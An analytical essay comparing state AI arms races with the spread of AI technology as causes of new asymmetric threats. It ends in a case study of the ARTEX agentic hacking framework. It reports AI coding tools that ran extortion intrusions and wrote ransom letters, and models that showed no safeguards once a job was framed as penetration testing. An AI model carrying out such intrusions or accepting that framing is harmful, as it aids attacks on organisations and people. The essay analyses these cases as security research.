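# Do AI arms races between states or the spread of the technology drive the new asymmetric threats?

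## The two explanations and who holds them

In 2025 an extortionist used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, against at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers and government bodies. According to Berger's *The Asymmetry of Adaptation*, the tool searched thousands of targets for weak points, collected employees' passwords, helped break into networks and wrote the ransom letters.

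Security scholars call a threat asymmetric when a weaker actor can do a stronger one harm out of proportion to its own resources. The weaker party is often a non-state actor, meaning an armed group, criminal gang, company or individual outside government. Bombers and guerrillas harmed states in this way long before computers. The newer worry is that AI-assisted hacking and cheap armed drones let small groups do things that until recently required a state's money and staff. Researchers disagree about what is causing this change.

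One camp holds that AI arms races between states are the main cause of the new asymmetric threats, because states pay for the capabilities, build them and hand them out. An AI arms race, in the broad sense, is a build-up in which rival states develop AI for military or strategic use in response to one another. It arises from what the political scientist Robert Jervis described in 1978 as the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to make itself safer tend to make other states less safe, and those states may then respond in kind.

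The other camp blames proliferation, the spread of a capability to actors who did not have it, whether by sale, theft, gift, published paper or download. Much of the current worry concerns open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, so the developer cannot cut off a user who turns out to be a criminal. Both camps accept that capabilities proliferate, but this one also claims that the technology would have spread and produced the threats even if no states had been racing.

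### The spread of the technology as the cause

The best-developed version of this view comes from Audrey Kurth Cronin, a scholar of terrorism whose book *Power to the People* appeared in 2019. Cronin distinguishes two kinds of technological revolution. In a closed one, as Cronin explains in *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, scientific and military elites can limit who gets a new technology, because it is expensive, hard to develop and secret. Nuclear weapons and radar are the standard examples. In an open revolution the technology spreads through ordinary commerce, and hobbyists and consumers can buy it, alter it and find new purposes for it. (Cronin keeps the word "proliferate" for closed technologies and says that open ones "diffuse". The broader sense of proliferation covers both.)

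Dynamite is the model case of open innovation. Alfred Nobel meant it for industry, and armies had little use for it because it was too unstable for long-range artillery. Anarchists and revolutionaries therefore worked out how to kill people with it before the military did. Nobel tried to keep control through patents and his own factories, but imitators soon sold as many as 125 varieties, and governments hesitated to regulate something that railways and mines depended on. Boyd Brown summarizes this history in his review of Cronin's book, one of three reviews that *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021) published with a reply from Cronin. *SWJ Book Review − Power to the People* (Stiles, 2023) reports, from the same book, that most of the European attacks took place within 200 miles of an explosives factory. Military rivalry between states plays no visible part in this history.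 If dynamite is the right precedent for AI, proliferation can explain the new threats without arms races.

Cronin's other historical case, the Kalashnikov rifle, or AK-47, supports that conclusion much less. Stalin kept the rifle secret and withheld it even from the North Korean army that the Soviet Union was arming. Khrushchev then used it to court allies and earn money, and within a few years factories in China, Egypt, Poland and East Germany were making it, while Yugoslavia worked out the design for itself. Rebels won 34.9% of their wars against states between 1900 and 1949 and 55% after 1950, and Cronin attributes part of the difference to the rifle. The Soviet Union built the weapon for its own army, and its search for allies started the weapon's spread to insurgencies around the world. Cronin classes the AK-47 as a closed innovation, which keeps the theory consistent, but it means that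 in one of the theory's two main cases the weapon spread through state patronage.

Today's open technologies have a similar history. By Cronin's own account, nearly all of them came out of publicly funded American research between the 1960s and the 1980s. A government network became the internet, and NASA and the Air Force drove the development of microprocessors. Around 1993 the government deliberately shared much of this technology, a decision Cronin treats as the start of the open era. A supporter of the arms-race explanation could read the same facts as a Cold War research programme whose products reached the public a generation later.

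In the roundtable, Deborah Avant objected on related grounds that Cronin sees a choice between order and anarchy, assumes that state power is most likely to manage violence well, and so overlooks how technology also helps states do harm. Avant added that the features that attract killers to a technology, such as cheapness and ease of use, also make it useful to everybody else, which makes regulation harder than the book allows. Jennifer Spindel thought that the political and social setting got too little attention in the later chapters and that the book focused too much on jihadist groups. Cronin accepted the point about jihadists. In reply to Avant, Cronin said that the book does describe abuses by states, but that its subject is how non-state actors innovate and that assessing state action "is not its main purpose".

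That is a fair defence of the book. Cronin shows well that open technologies reach violent people through markets, but because the book sets state action aside, it can't show that states matter less than markets do.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps reaches the proliferation view by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Building a nuclear weapon takes a great deal of money, natural resources and scientific expertise, and the few states that have all three also have strong reasons not to share. Kreps (2021) argues in *Democratizing Harm* that AI lacks these natural barriers. Some of the algorithms are free to copy, most uses have nothing to do with national security, and companies and universities do more of the development than governments do. Kreps put worldwide investment in self-driving vehicles alone at $7.7 billion, compared with the $4 billion or so that the American defence sector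 was expected to spend on AI research in 2020.

Five years on, half of this argument needs amending, because training a leading model now takes enormous amounts of capital. But AI is still cheap to acquire, which is what matters for an armed group. Fishman (2026) updates the argument in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*. Open-weight models are weaker than the best closed ones, but they run on simple devices and nobody supervises their use. A mediocre model will do, because a terrorist group can tolerate a level of targeting error that an army could not. Fishman complains that security analysts default to competition between states and neglect all this. (The article includes a disclosure that Fishman's company sells safety services to AI developers.) Kreps acknowledges a case that could support the other explanation. Where militaries rather than companies have developed an AI system,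 a group that wants it must steal it or form a relationship with one of the producers.

Max Berger states the proliferation explanation most bluntly, in the working paper that describes the extortion case. Berger writes that scholars who treat competition between states as the driver have mistaken an effect for a cause, and that the technology spreads first and the arms race follows. This is one author's draft, and Berger asserts that order of events more than he demonstrates it. The body of the paper surveys what non-state actors can now do, which cannot establish which came first. Its drone examples include AI-equipped drones tested in the war in Ukraine, Iranian components in Houthi aircraft and Turkish-made attack drones held by Libyan militias, and states are prominent in all three.

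Berger's position also shifts between his opening and his conclusion. By the end he locates the centre of the change in a handful of AI companies, and expressly not in the technology itself. He likens their internal debates over what to release to "private arms-control negotiations". Release decisions are therefore a third candidate cause. A company chooses whether to release a model, so its decision is neither a move by a state against a rival nor the more or less automatic spread that the word "proliferation" suggests. Even if these decisions matter a great deal, the question remains what pushes companies to make them, and both of the original explanations become relevant again there.

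### Rivalry between states as the cause

The arms-race explanation is strongest when it rests on several things that states do. States fund research that private money would not have funded at the time, as the history of the internet suggests. They test the results in war, where others can watch. They sponsor non-state actors with weapons, parts, training or money, because a proxy is cheaper and more deniable than an army. They also press their own companies to work faster.

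Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, has collected examples of American officials putting this pressure on companies. Vice President Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control. Senator Ted Cruz has argued that the United States should beat China by out-innovating it, not by burdening developers with rules. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered AI into a range of military systems, arguing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what people want from it. If officials cite a rival to talk companies and legislators out of precautions, then states are driving some of what looks like the free spread of technology.

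Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) give the most careful recent treatment of war as a channel in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*. The paper covers all wars other than direct fights between great powers, including civil wars, proxy wars and wars between smaller states. They judge that such wars are "likely" to speed up military AI competition because the fighting demonstrates new capabilities and spreads them. As evidence, they cite the military know-how that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange.

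They also think terrorists can gain practical knowledge from these wars that they can't get from a download, such as how to use a weapon under real conditions and get around countermeasures. They treat the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism as the product of three factors: how often people attempt an attack, how often they succeed, and how severe the result is. They judge that transfer from conflict zones is unlikely to raise the number of attempts, but likely to raise the success rate in the near term and highly likely to do so as AI advances. They call greater severity a "realistic possibility". These phrases come from a scale that British intelligence analysts use, on which "likely" means a probability of roughly 55 to 75%. The three researchers are "moderately confident" in this pathway as a whole.

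Their example shows how hard the evidence is to interpret. Mexican cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022, and 260 in the first half of 2023. Press reports have also described cartel-linked men joining Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly drones. Kempkey and colleagues do not link the two, because the attacks had multiplied before the reports appeared. They add that the transfer so far has been of human skill, not knowledge of AI.

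Two further cautions in the paper limit its use as evidence for the arms-race explanation. Its judgements give the direction of an effect but not its size, so "highly likely" could describe a very small change. Every pathway also assumes that non-state actors and smaller powers obtain capable AI, whether through military competition or because models improve and developers release them openly. Since the argument assumes proliferation, it can hardly be used to show that rivalry causes it. War is also distinct from an arms race, since a civil war may spread drone skills widely even though no great power helped start it.

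### Whether there is an arms race to blame

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, has the more basic objection that military AI competition, though real and dangerous, is not an arms race. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) he uses a test from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who in 1979 defined an arms race as abnormal growth in military spending by two or more states at once, caused by their rivalry rather than by domestic politics. Military budgets normally grow by 4 or 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10%, sometimes by 20 or 25%. Scharre compared these rates with an estimate that the United States spent $5 billion on AI research and development for defence in 2020, about 0.7% of the military budget. In a conversation with Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025,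 he put the share at about 1% and called the situation "clearly not an arms race". He thinks the United States and China are instead competing over which military can learn to use the technology.

The number, at least, is now far out of date as a guide to what the Pentagon wants. The *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, requests $102.5 billion for AI and autonomy within a total of $1,450 billion. More than half of the $102.5 billion is for drones, including $14.4 billion for defenses against drones and $13.5 billion for logistics, which can hardly be called AI. The lines that are plainly AI, mostly computing infrastructure, come to $48.9 billion. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports $58.5 billion for a different category that combines AI with joint command and control.

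| What is counted | Amount | Share of the military total |
|---|---|---|
| AI research and development, 2020 (estimate cited by Scharre) | $5 billion | 0.7% |
| AI lines only, 2027 request | $48.9 billion | 3.4% |
| AI with joint command and control, 2027 request | $58.5 billion | 4.0% |
| AI and autonomy including all drone lines, 2027 request | $102.5 billion | 7.1% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the first is an estimate of research spending and the others are requests that include purchases. Even so, the narrowest count for 2027 is nearly ten times the 2020 figure in dollars and about five times as a share. The budget of the office that tests autonomous weapons would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion in one year, which Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes as apparently the largest one-year increase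 of any defence programme. The whole military request was 42% above the current year's budget. Growth like that would be several times Wallace's threshold.

But Congress has not provided the money and may never do so. Only $1 billion of the $54.6 billion is in the regular budget, according to *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (Breaking Defense, 2026). The rest, like the whole $102.5 billion, is in a separate $350 billion package that needs its own bill under reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority. In October, Hegseth was still asking for about $50 billion of that package and talking of attack drones by the million (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). By mid-November, the full request looked unlikely to pass (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense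 Package*). A week later, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said that a bill of that size was "not going to happen" (quoted in Newsroom America, 2026, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*).

Senators have kept part of the request in their regular defence bill for 2027. The bill comes to nearly $1.1 trillion and includes almost $69 billion that the administration had wanted as one-time money, with drones among the priorities, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. If the $1.5 trillion request is 42% above this year's budget, then this year's budget is about $1.06 trillion, and the Senate bill would barely increase it. The comparison is loose because the bill leaves out military construction and nuclear weapons. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* calls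 the sum the largest annual discretionary investment in defence in American history after inflation, but notes that it is only 3.22% of national income, well under the Cold War average. Whether the United States meets Wallace's standard in 2027 therefore depends mostly on the rest of the request, which is in a single bill that its sponsors' own party doubts.

The other parts of Wallace's definition are no easier to satisfy. He required abnormal growth on both sides, but an American budget is evidence about only one. He also required the rivalry to cause the growth, but some of the present pressure on the budget comes from wars. The House chairman said that any smaller package would have to deal with the hole that Venezuela and Iran had made in the defence budget. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, points out that the president ordered faster military adoption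 of AI in June, then made an emergency spending request that had no dedicated money for the software. This is some evidence against a race, since governments in one usually fund it. Lackey says that his firm sells such software, but the omission is a matter of record.

Scharre's figure is out of date, but his conclusion has held up better than one might expect. That conclusion weakens the arms-race explanation less than it first appears to, for two reasons. First, the explanation requires states to build and pass on capabilities because of each other, but it does not require their total spending to jump. Scharre accepts that a security dilemma is at work and warns that the mere belief in a race could lead militaries to field systems before testing them. Second, and more importantly, spending is a poor gauge of this danger because asymmetric threats are cheap by definition. Scharre's own example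 in the Rodriguez interview is Ukraine, which spent a few tens of millions of dollars on explosive drone boats and used them to neutralise much of Russia's Black Sea fleet. A state could equip and train a dozen proxy groups for a negligible share of the Pentagon's budget.

However, this reply makes the arms-race explanation harder to test. If the explanation no longer depends on abnormal spending, almost any government involvement can seem to confirm it, so such involvement is weak evidence for it. Its defenders have to say what they would expect to see if they were wrong, which requires finding cases where the technology is spreading without an arms race, or the reverse.

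### Four causal patterns

The disagreement looks like a choice between two answers, but the positions above allow at least four arrangements of cause and effect.

1. The race causes proliferation. States develop capabilities against each other, and these leak, or get sold, or go to proxies. The AK-47 followed this course.
2. Proliferation causes the race. A technology spreads through markets, every state sees that others have it or soon will, and each builds up in response. This is Berger's view. It fits part of what Kempkey and colleagues describe as well, since they expect the spread of battlefield skills to feed military competition.
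3. Commercial progress causes both. Companies improve AI for profit, and both armies and criminals then pick up the results. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races*, from a policy institute in Washington, gives this pattern some support: profit drives innovation in AI, and the leading companies are not building weapons. Race and proliferation would then rise together without either one causing the other.
4. Each needs the other. A commercial drone is a toy until somebody with battlefield experience teaches a group to arm it, and the teacher is of little use to a group that cannot buy drones. Statisticians call this an interaction: two causes together produce more than the sum of what each produces alone.

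These patterns can hold in different cases. Hacking and drones need not have the same causal history, and dynamite and the Kalashnikov plainly did not. One pattern can also turn into another, as when a government pays for a technology in one decade and hobbyists develop it further in the next. Many of the disagreements between the two camps may depend on which stage each account starts from.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If rivalry is the main cause, the promising measures are agreements between rivals to limit what they field, what they give to proxies, and how quickly they put untested systems into use. Controls on who may buy a drone or query a model would not address the cause, since a determined state sponsor would evade them. If proliferation is the main cause, controls on access are the useful measures, because a treaty between Washington and Beijing would not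 stop the extortionist with the programming tool. Kreps doubts that outright bans could work, because AI is too widespread to enforce them, and prefers measures such as software that restricts where commercial drones can fly. Fishman would regulate how people use models but not how developers train them.

Access controls are more practical for some technologies than for others. Spindel observes that Nobel had no way of knowing who was using his dynamite, whereas drones from the Chinese maker DJI sent their location back to the company at every launch. A company that runs a model on its own servers keeps similar control over it, but control over an open-weight model ends once someone has downloaded the file. The decision to release the model therefore matters most, and explaining what drives the new threats includes explaining why companies and governments favour release.

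A wrong diagnosis could also do harm. American officials cite the race with China as a reason to regulate AI companies lightly. That policy addresses the right problem if the danger comes from rivalry, though it may well make the rivalry worse. If the danger comes from proliferation, the policy removes controls that would have helped. The outlook is somewhat better only if each cause needs the other, because removing either would then prevent more than its own share of the harm, and a government that could not reach an agreement with its rivals could still take useful measures at home.

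## What evidence would tell the two explanations apart

A cause can be the "primary driver" of a threat in three senses. Without it, the capability might not exist, might never reach the attacker, or might reach an attacker who had no wish to use it. A commercial inventor created dynamite, ordinary trade spread it, and revolutionary politics gave attackers a reason to use it. The Kalashnikov was developed for the Soviet army, Soviet diplomacy spread it, and rebels used it because of their own quarrels with their governments.

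Disputes about what drives these threats often confuse why a capability exists with how it reaches people. Someone who points out that the internet began as a government network is explaining the first, and someone who replies that anybody can order a drone online is explaining the second. Both can be right because they are answering different questions.

The attacker's motive is the least useful evidence for telling the two explanations apart. Extortionists wanted money and insurgents wanted territory long before either had AI, so those motives cannot by themselves explain why the threat grew. Attacks ordered by a government are the exception, because rivalry between states is then also the motive.

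The remaining questions can be answered, at least for one capability over one period. Would the capability exist by now if states were not rivals? Did a state give it to the attacker? How many of the attacks would still have happened without the rivalry, or without the open market? The words "by now" matter because rivalry may only have sped up development. If companies would have built the same capability ten years later anyway, rivalry is to blame for ten years of attacks but not for the long-run threat.

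### Necessary evidence and near-conclusive evidence

Political scientists with too few cases for statistics often use process tracing, which means checking an explanation against evidence of how events unfolded within a single case. Stephen Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) grades such evidence by two properties of the prediction behind it, certainty and uniqueness. A prediction is certain if the evidence must exist whenever the explanation is right, and unique if no other explanation predicts the same evidence.

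A prediction that is certain but not unique gives what Van Evera calls a hoop test. If the accused was not in the state on the day of the murder, he is innocent, but being there proves very little because many other people were there too. A smoking-gun test relies on a prediction that is unique but not certain. A suspect holding a smoking gun moments after the shot is almost certainly guilty, but a suspect without one may be guilty too. Film from a bank's security camera can establish either guilt or innocence, which Van Evera calls doubly decisive. Most evidence in politics is neither certain nor unique. Such evidence is a straw in the wind, useful only in combination with other evidence.

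The arms-race explanation requires that some state action came before the attacks and contributed to them. This is usually true, but it is weak evidence because governments have been involved in most technologies. A ministry's order to give a group a weapon it could not have bought, with the rival state named as the reason, would strongly confirm the explanation.

Failing to find such an order would prove little. Van Evera describes a similar dispute about the Spanish-American War of 1898, which some historians blame on a conspiracy of American leaders who wanted the Philippines. Others object that no diary, private letter or official archive mentions one, and the first group replies that good conspirators leave no records. They disagree about how certain a conspiracy was to leave records. Covert sponsorship of armed groups raises the same problem, so defenders of the arms-race explanation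 need evidence that is harder to hide than an order, such as weapon parts, payments and trainers.

The proliferation explanation requires that groups without a state sponsor be able to get the capability. If only sponsored groups had it after some years, the explanation would fail this hoop test. Smoking-gun evidence for the explanation would be a group with no sponsor that built the capability from civilian products, in a place where rival powers had nothing at stake. The anarchists who used dynamite come close to meeting this description.

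How strong a clue is depends on what else one knows. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) illustrates this with a Sherlock Holmes story in which a savage blow has killed a racehorse's trainer and one suspect is a timid man. If timid men never strike such blows, his timidity rules him out, and he has failed what is called a hoop test. If they seldom do, his timidity is only weak evidence of innocence, called a straw in the wind. Similarly, an Iranian component in a militia's drone is nearly conclusive evidence of a state sponsor if only the Iranian government could have supplied it, but weak evidence if a dealer sells it online.

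Refuting the arms-race explanation would not establish that proliferation drives the new threats, because both explanations can be right and both can be wrong. Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, calls mutually exclusive explanations "exceedingly rare" in social science. A rebel group that drops a sponsor's explosives from a shop-bought drone, for example, is evidence for both. Both could fail if a company's own decisions mattered more than either. Collier adds that single decisive tests are rare, though several weaker ones together can sometimes settle the question.

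### Six tests

| Test | What the arms-race explanation predicts | What the proliferation explanation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Origin: who built the capability and paid for it? | A government, with a rival in mind | Companies, universities or hobbyists, for civilian users |
| Route: how did it reach the attacker? | A state handed it over, or built it and lost it | The attacker bought, downloaded or copied it |
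| Motive: why did the supplier let it go? | To weaken or outpace a rival state | For profit, reputation or open science |
| Timing: what came just before the attacks rose? | A state build-up, a war or a transfer | A commercial release or a fall in price |
| Variation: who gains the capability? | Mostly groups with a state sponsor | Groups with and without a sponsor |
| Removal: what makes attacks fall? | States stop supplying | Shops and websites stop supplying |

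**Origin** is the easiest of these to look up and probably the easiest to misuse. Epidemiologists face a similar problem with the attributable fraction, the share of disease that would disappear if people's exposure to some risk disappeared. Levine (2006) points out in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* that a researcher can inflate this number just by defining the exposure broadly. If being over 15 counts as a risk factor for breast cancer, it "explains" 100% of cases. Counting any government money in a technology's history is about as broad, and would make state rivalry the origin of practically every electronic device. A fair test would require that the state paid because of a rival and that private funders were unlikely to have paid for the same work soon afterwards. Even then, origin shows only why the capability exists.

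Evidence about how a group obtained its weapon tends to be better, because parts, purchase records and downloaded files leave traces. But a weapon can arrive by several routes at once, with the aircraft coming from a shop, the explosive from an army depot and the pilot from a training camp. Counting the parts would favour the spread explanation, since most parts are cheap and commercial. It makes more sense to ask which part the group could not have replaced. States also disguise gifts as sales by using trading companies. When thieves steal a hacking tool from an intelligence service and publish it, the case supports both explanations, because the arms race accounts for the tool's existence but its later spread requires no rivalry between states.

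Evidence of **motive** depends heavily on what suppliers say about themselves. A company that wants light regulation can mention China whatever its real reason for releasing a model. Historians face a similar problem with a meeting in December 1912 between Kaiser Wilhelm II and his military leaders. Some read the discussion as proof that the German elite was plotting a major war, while others, as Van Evera recounts, think the Kaiser was venting. What suppliers say privately before a decision is better evidence than what they say publicly after it. Motives can also be nested, since a company may seek profit in a market that defence contracts created.

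Timing is most useful for ruling an explanation out, because a cause cannot come after its effect. The Mexican cartels' drone attacks had already multiplied by the end of 2021, well before the press reports that Kempkey and colleagues cite of cartel-linked men training with Ukraine's International Legion. Those reports don't establish when the training began, but Ukraine founded the Legion only in February 2022, so it cannot have caused the early rise, though it may have contributed to later attacks.

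Even if an arms race came before the threats, it may not have caused them. In Van Evera's example, sales of mittens and snow blowers in the northern United States rise and fall together because of the winter. Commercial progress in AI could likewise be driving both the arms race and the threats.

Researchers can compare armed groups that have a sponsor with groups that don't, such as the Houthis and Islamic State, but the comparison has two opposite biases. Sponsors may pick groups that are already competent, which makes sponsorship look more powerful than it is. Groups without a sponsor may copy those that have one, which makes it look less powerful. The comparison is also limited to showing whether having a sponsor matters. It can't show whether the rivalry between the United States and China does, because that rivalry is the same for every group.

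**Removing a product from the market** comes closest to an experiment. The 2026 takedown of ARTEX is one example, from AI-assisted hacking, and export bans and sales stops are others. If attackers switch to another supplier within a week, attacks will hardly fall, even though the technology was essential to them. This would show that the product was replaceable, not that proliferation was harmless. Police may also arrest people on the day they shut down a website, and any fall in attacks may then be due to the arrests.

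The effect of removing a cause also depends on how someone removes it. Levine's example is obesity. Persuading people to eat and exercise differently would reduce it, and so would mass liposuction, but the effects on deaths would be very different. "Removing state rivalry" is vague in the same way. A treaty between two stable governments and the collapse of one of them would both end an arms race, but only the collapse would leave arsenals unguarded.

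### When the causes interact

When arms races and the spread of the technology both contribute to a threat, it can be impossible to say how much of the harm each caused. The geneticist Richard Lewontin explained why in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974), an essay about genes and environment. If two men lay bricks to build a wall, we can compare their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare their contributions by measuring the volumes of mortar and brick, because each man's work has its effect only through the other's.

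The philosopher Elliott Sober develops the point in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988) by separating two questions. The first is how much each cause contributed, which has an answer when each cause has its own effect regardless of the others, as separate forces on an object do in Newton's mechanics. The second is which cause made the greater difference, and the answer depends on what we compare the actual situation with.

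An invented example shows what goes wrong. Suppose a region would suffer the following numbers of attacks a year:

| | No proliferation | Proliferation |
|---|---|---|
| **No arms race** | 10 | 40 |
| **Arms race** | 20 | 100 |

The race alone adds 10 attacks to the original 10, and proliferation alone adds 30. If the effects just added up, the region would have 50 attacks when both causes were present. It has 100, so the other 50 come from the interaction between the two causes.

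In the removal test, ending the race prevents 60 of the region's 100 attacks, leaving 40, and ending proliferation prevents 80, leaving 20. Advocates of either explanation can therefore truthfully say that their cause accounts for most of the attacks. But the two figures add up to 140, which is more than the 100 attacks that happened and the 90 that the two causes added. The 50 interaction attacks are counted twice because removing either cause prevents them.

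According to Levine, when epidemiologists calculate the share of cases attributable to each risk separately, the shares usually add up to more than 100%, because removing any one of the causes a case needs would have prevented it. Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their estimates of the catastrophic risk that small wars add. They do not model interactions between pathways, so they may understate the total where pathways reinforce one another, and may count the spread of AI more than once where several pathways depend on it.

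Both 60 and 80 are correct for a government that can remove only one of the two causes. Adding them would overstate the effect of removing both, because a government that has already ended proliferation prevents only 10 more attacks by ending the race.

The standard way to make the shares add up is a method the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. It adds the causes one at a time, credits each with the change it makes when added, and averages that credit over every possible order. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021), which applies the method to changes in data, explains that a cause's contribution depends on which causes are already present, and that averaging removes the need to choose an order.

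| Order of arrival | Added by the race | Added by proliferation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race first | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| Proliferation first | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 35 | 55 | 90 |

Giving each cause its separate effect plus half of the interaction produces the same numbers, 10 plus 25 for the race and 30 plus 25 for proliferation. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) includes a proof that the two methods agree for any number of causes if each interaction is shared equally among the causes involved. Disease researchers use the same arithmetic but remove risks instead of adding them. Ferguson, O’Connell and O’Donnell applied it to the risk factors for stroke in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (2020).

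So proliferation gets 55 of the 90 extra attacks and the race gets 35, which is a fair division of their joint result on one understanding of fairness. Ending the race would prevent 60 attacks if proliferation continues and 10 if it does not, so the 35 is not a forecast of that effect. Nor does it identify 35 particular attacks that the race caused.

Shapley's method is fair partly because it gives both orders equal weight. One of its conditions is symmetry, the rule that interchangeable members get equal shares. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) explains that dropping symmetry while keeping a few basic conditions allows any other weighting of the orders. In the example, the weighting determines which cause gets the larger share, even though the attacks stay the same. The shares are equal at 45 each if "proliferation first" carries 70% of the weight, and above that the race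 is the bigger cause.

A historian might want to consider the causes in the order they occurred, crediting each with the attacks it added. When two causes reinforce each other, this method credits the later one with the whole interaction. Berger holds that the technology spread first and the race followed, so the method credits 60 extra attacks to the race and only 30 to proliferation, which favours the explanation Berger rejects. Berger could reply that proliferation also caused the race, so all 90 extra attacks should be credited to proliferation.

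The reply is a good one, and it exposes an assumption in the table, which treats the causes as independent when one may cause the other. Ferguson and colleagues stress this point about disease. A change of diet also changes blood pressure, so a researcher who removes the bad diet but holds blood pressure fixed will misjudge the diet's importance. If rivalry between states drives some of the proliferation, ending the race will leave fewer than 40 attacks, perhaps as few as 10. Averaging cannot show which cause drives the other, so we need evidence about origin, motive and timing.

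Even a correct estimate of how much each cause contributes would be a poor guide to policy. Lewontin argued that even if genes account for all the variation in a trait, a simple change in the environment may alter it completely. By the same reasoning, a government could accept that rivalry deserves most of the blame and still do better by restricting sales, if that is what it can do.

### What is hard to measure

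The example gave all four numbers, but researchers have at most a rough estimate of one, the number of attacks with both causes present. That estimate depends on how many attacks are detected and reported. Suppose a country suffers a steady 200 attacks a year, and a new reporting law raises the share that victims report from 10% to 30%. Recorded attacks then rise from 20 to 60 a year, and the threat seems to have tripled. New monitoring software or a burst of press interest can produce a similar apparent increase.

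Uneven reporting also distorts the comparison between hosted and open-weight models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can see some of the misuse and report it, but nobody has an equivalent log when a criminal runs an open-weight model on their own computer. Published cases may therefore overstate the role of hosted commercial models, and counting them would be an unreliable way to judge which kind of release does more harm.

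Attribution, or establishing who carried out an attack and who helped, introduces errors in both directions that do not cancel out. State sponsors hide their involvement, so some attacks that belong to the arms-race explanation will look like the work of independent criminals. But a company that has lost its customers' data may prefer to blame a foreign intelligence service, because that makes the company look less careless. Technical evidence may not settle the question, since hackers can borrow one another's tools and a common commercial drone part reveals little about who paid for it. An accurate data set would therefore class many attacks as "unknown", and a conclusion is weak if it changes when those cases are moved from one explanation to the other.

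Evidence from a world without state rivalry is the hardest to get, because nobody has observed one. The period after the Cold War is probably the closest case. Kalyvas and Balcells (2010), in *International System and Technologies of Rebellion*, compared civil wars from 1944 to 2004. They found that irregular wars, in which weaker rebels rely on ambush and harassment, made up 66% of civil wars during the Cold War and 26% after 1991. They argue that the superpowers had strengthened both governments and rebels, but that rebels had gained more. This is respectable evidence that rivalry between states can sustain asymmetric conflict on a large scale.

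The end of the Cold War is still an imperfect test of what happens when rivalry is removed. The Soviet Union's collapse also broke up multiethnic states, weakened governments that had depended on a patron, and put cheap weapons from the former Soviet republics on the market, so one kind of proliferation rose as rivalry fell. The share of irregular wars fell partly because other kinds of war became more common, including wars in which the government was as poorly armed as the rebels. Earlier statistical studies had found that the end of the Cold War made no difference to how likely civil wars were to start, so rivalry may have affected how rebels fought more than whether they fought.

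Kalyvas and Balcells also warn against judging from short trends. The number of civil wars peaked in the early 1990s and then declined, so the end of the Cold War looked like a disaster in 1992 and an improvement by 2005. Any record of hacking with modern language models is much shorter than those 13 years.

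## ARTEX and the rise of AI-assisted hacking in 2026

In the summer of 2026, a Chinese security engineer put a free program called ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub. ARTEX is an agentic hacking framework, software that lets a language model carry out the steps of a network intrusion with little human help. Criminals and state-backed groups were using it within weeks. Its author took it down on 8 October, but copies kept spreading, and by early December the FBI had issued two public warnings.

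ARTEX is an unusually good case for comparing the two explanations, arms races between states and the spread of the technology, because much of what happened was public. Anyone could download the tool, so investigators don't have to infer from the damage how the attackers got it. The takedown also comes close to testing what happens when a suspected cause is removed, though what it removed was narrower than would be ideal.

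### What the program does

ARTEX's author says the tool is for penetration testing, in which an organisation authorises someone to break into its systems and report the weak points. The operator names a target and a goal in ordinary language. According to IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026), which draws on research by the security company Wiz, one AI agent then picks each step and others carry it out with standard security tools. They add whatever they learn, even from failed attempts, to a shared record that the planning agent consults before picking the next step. Wiz saw some sessions last 24 to 30 hours.

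ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the operator must connect one. It works with leading American models such as Claude and GPT and with Chinese ones such as DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. According to the FBI's first alert, most of which appears in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), attackers mostly chose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. These are capable and fairly cheap, and the FBI observed no safeguards in them when the user described the job as penetration testing.

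An attacker thus needs both a framework and access to a model, and may get them in quite different ways.

### From GitHub to the FBI's alerts

The developer goes by Autumn-27 on GitHub. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, identifies him as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer, and dates the release to August, while the FBI and Wiz date the release to July. Attackers began using the tool quickly in either case, since the FBI dates malicious use to August at the latest.

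South Korean financial institutions were among the first known victims, between late September and early October. The security company CrowdStrike found that the attacker had used ARTEX alongside Claude. It judged with moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money, as Poireault (2026) reports in *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*. The FBI says the attacks exposed personal information on about 67,000 people.

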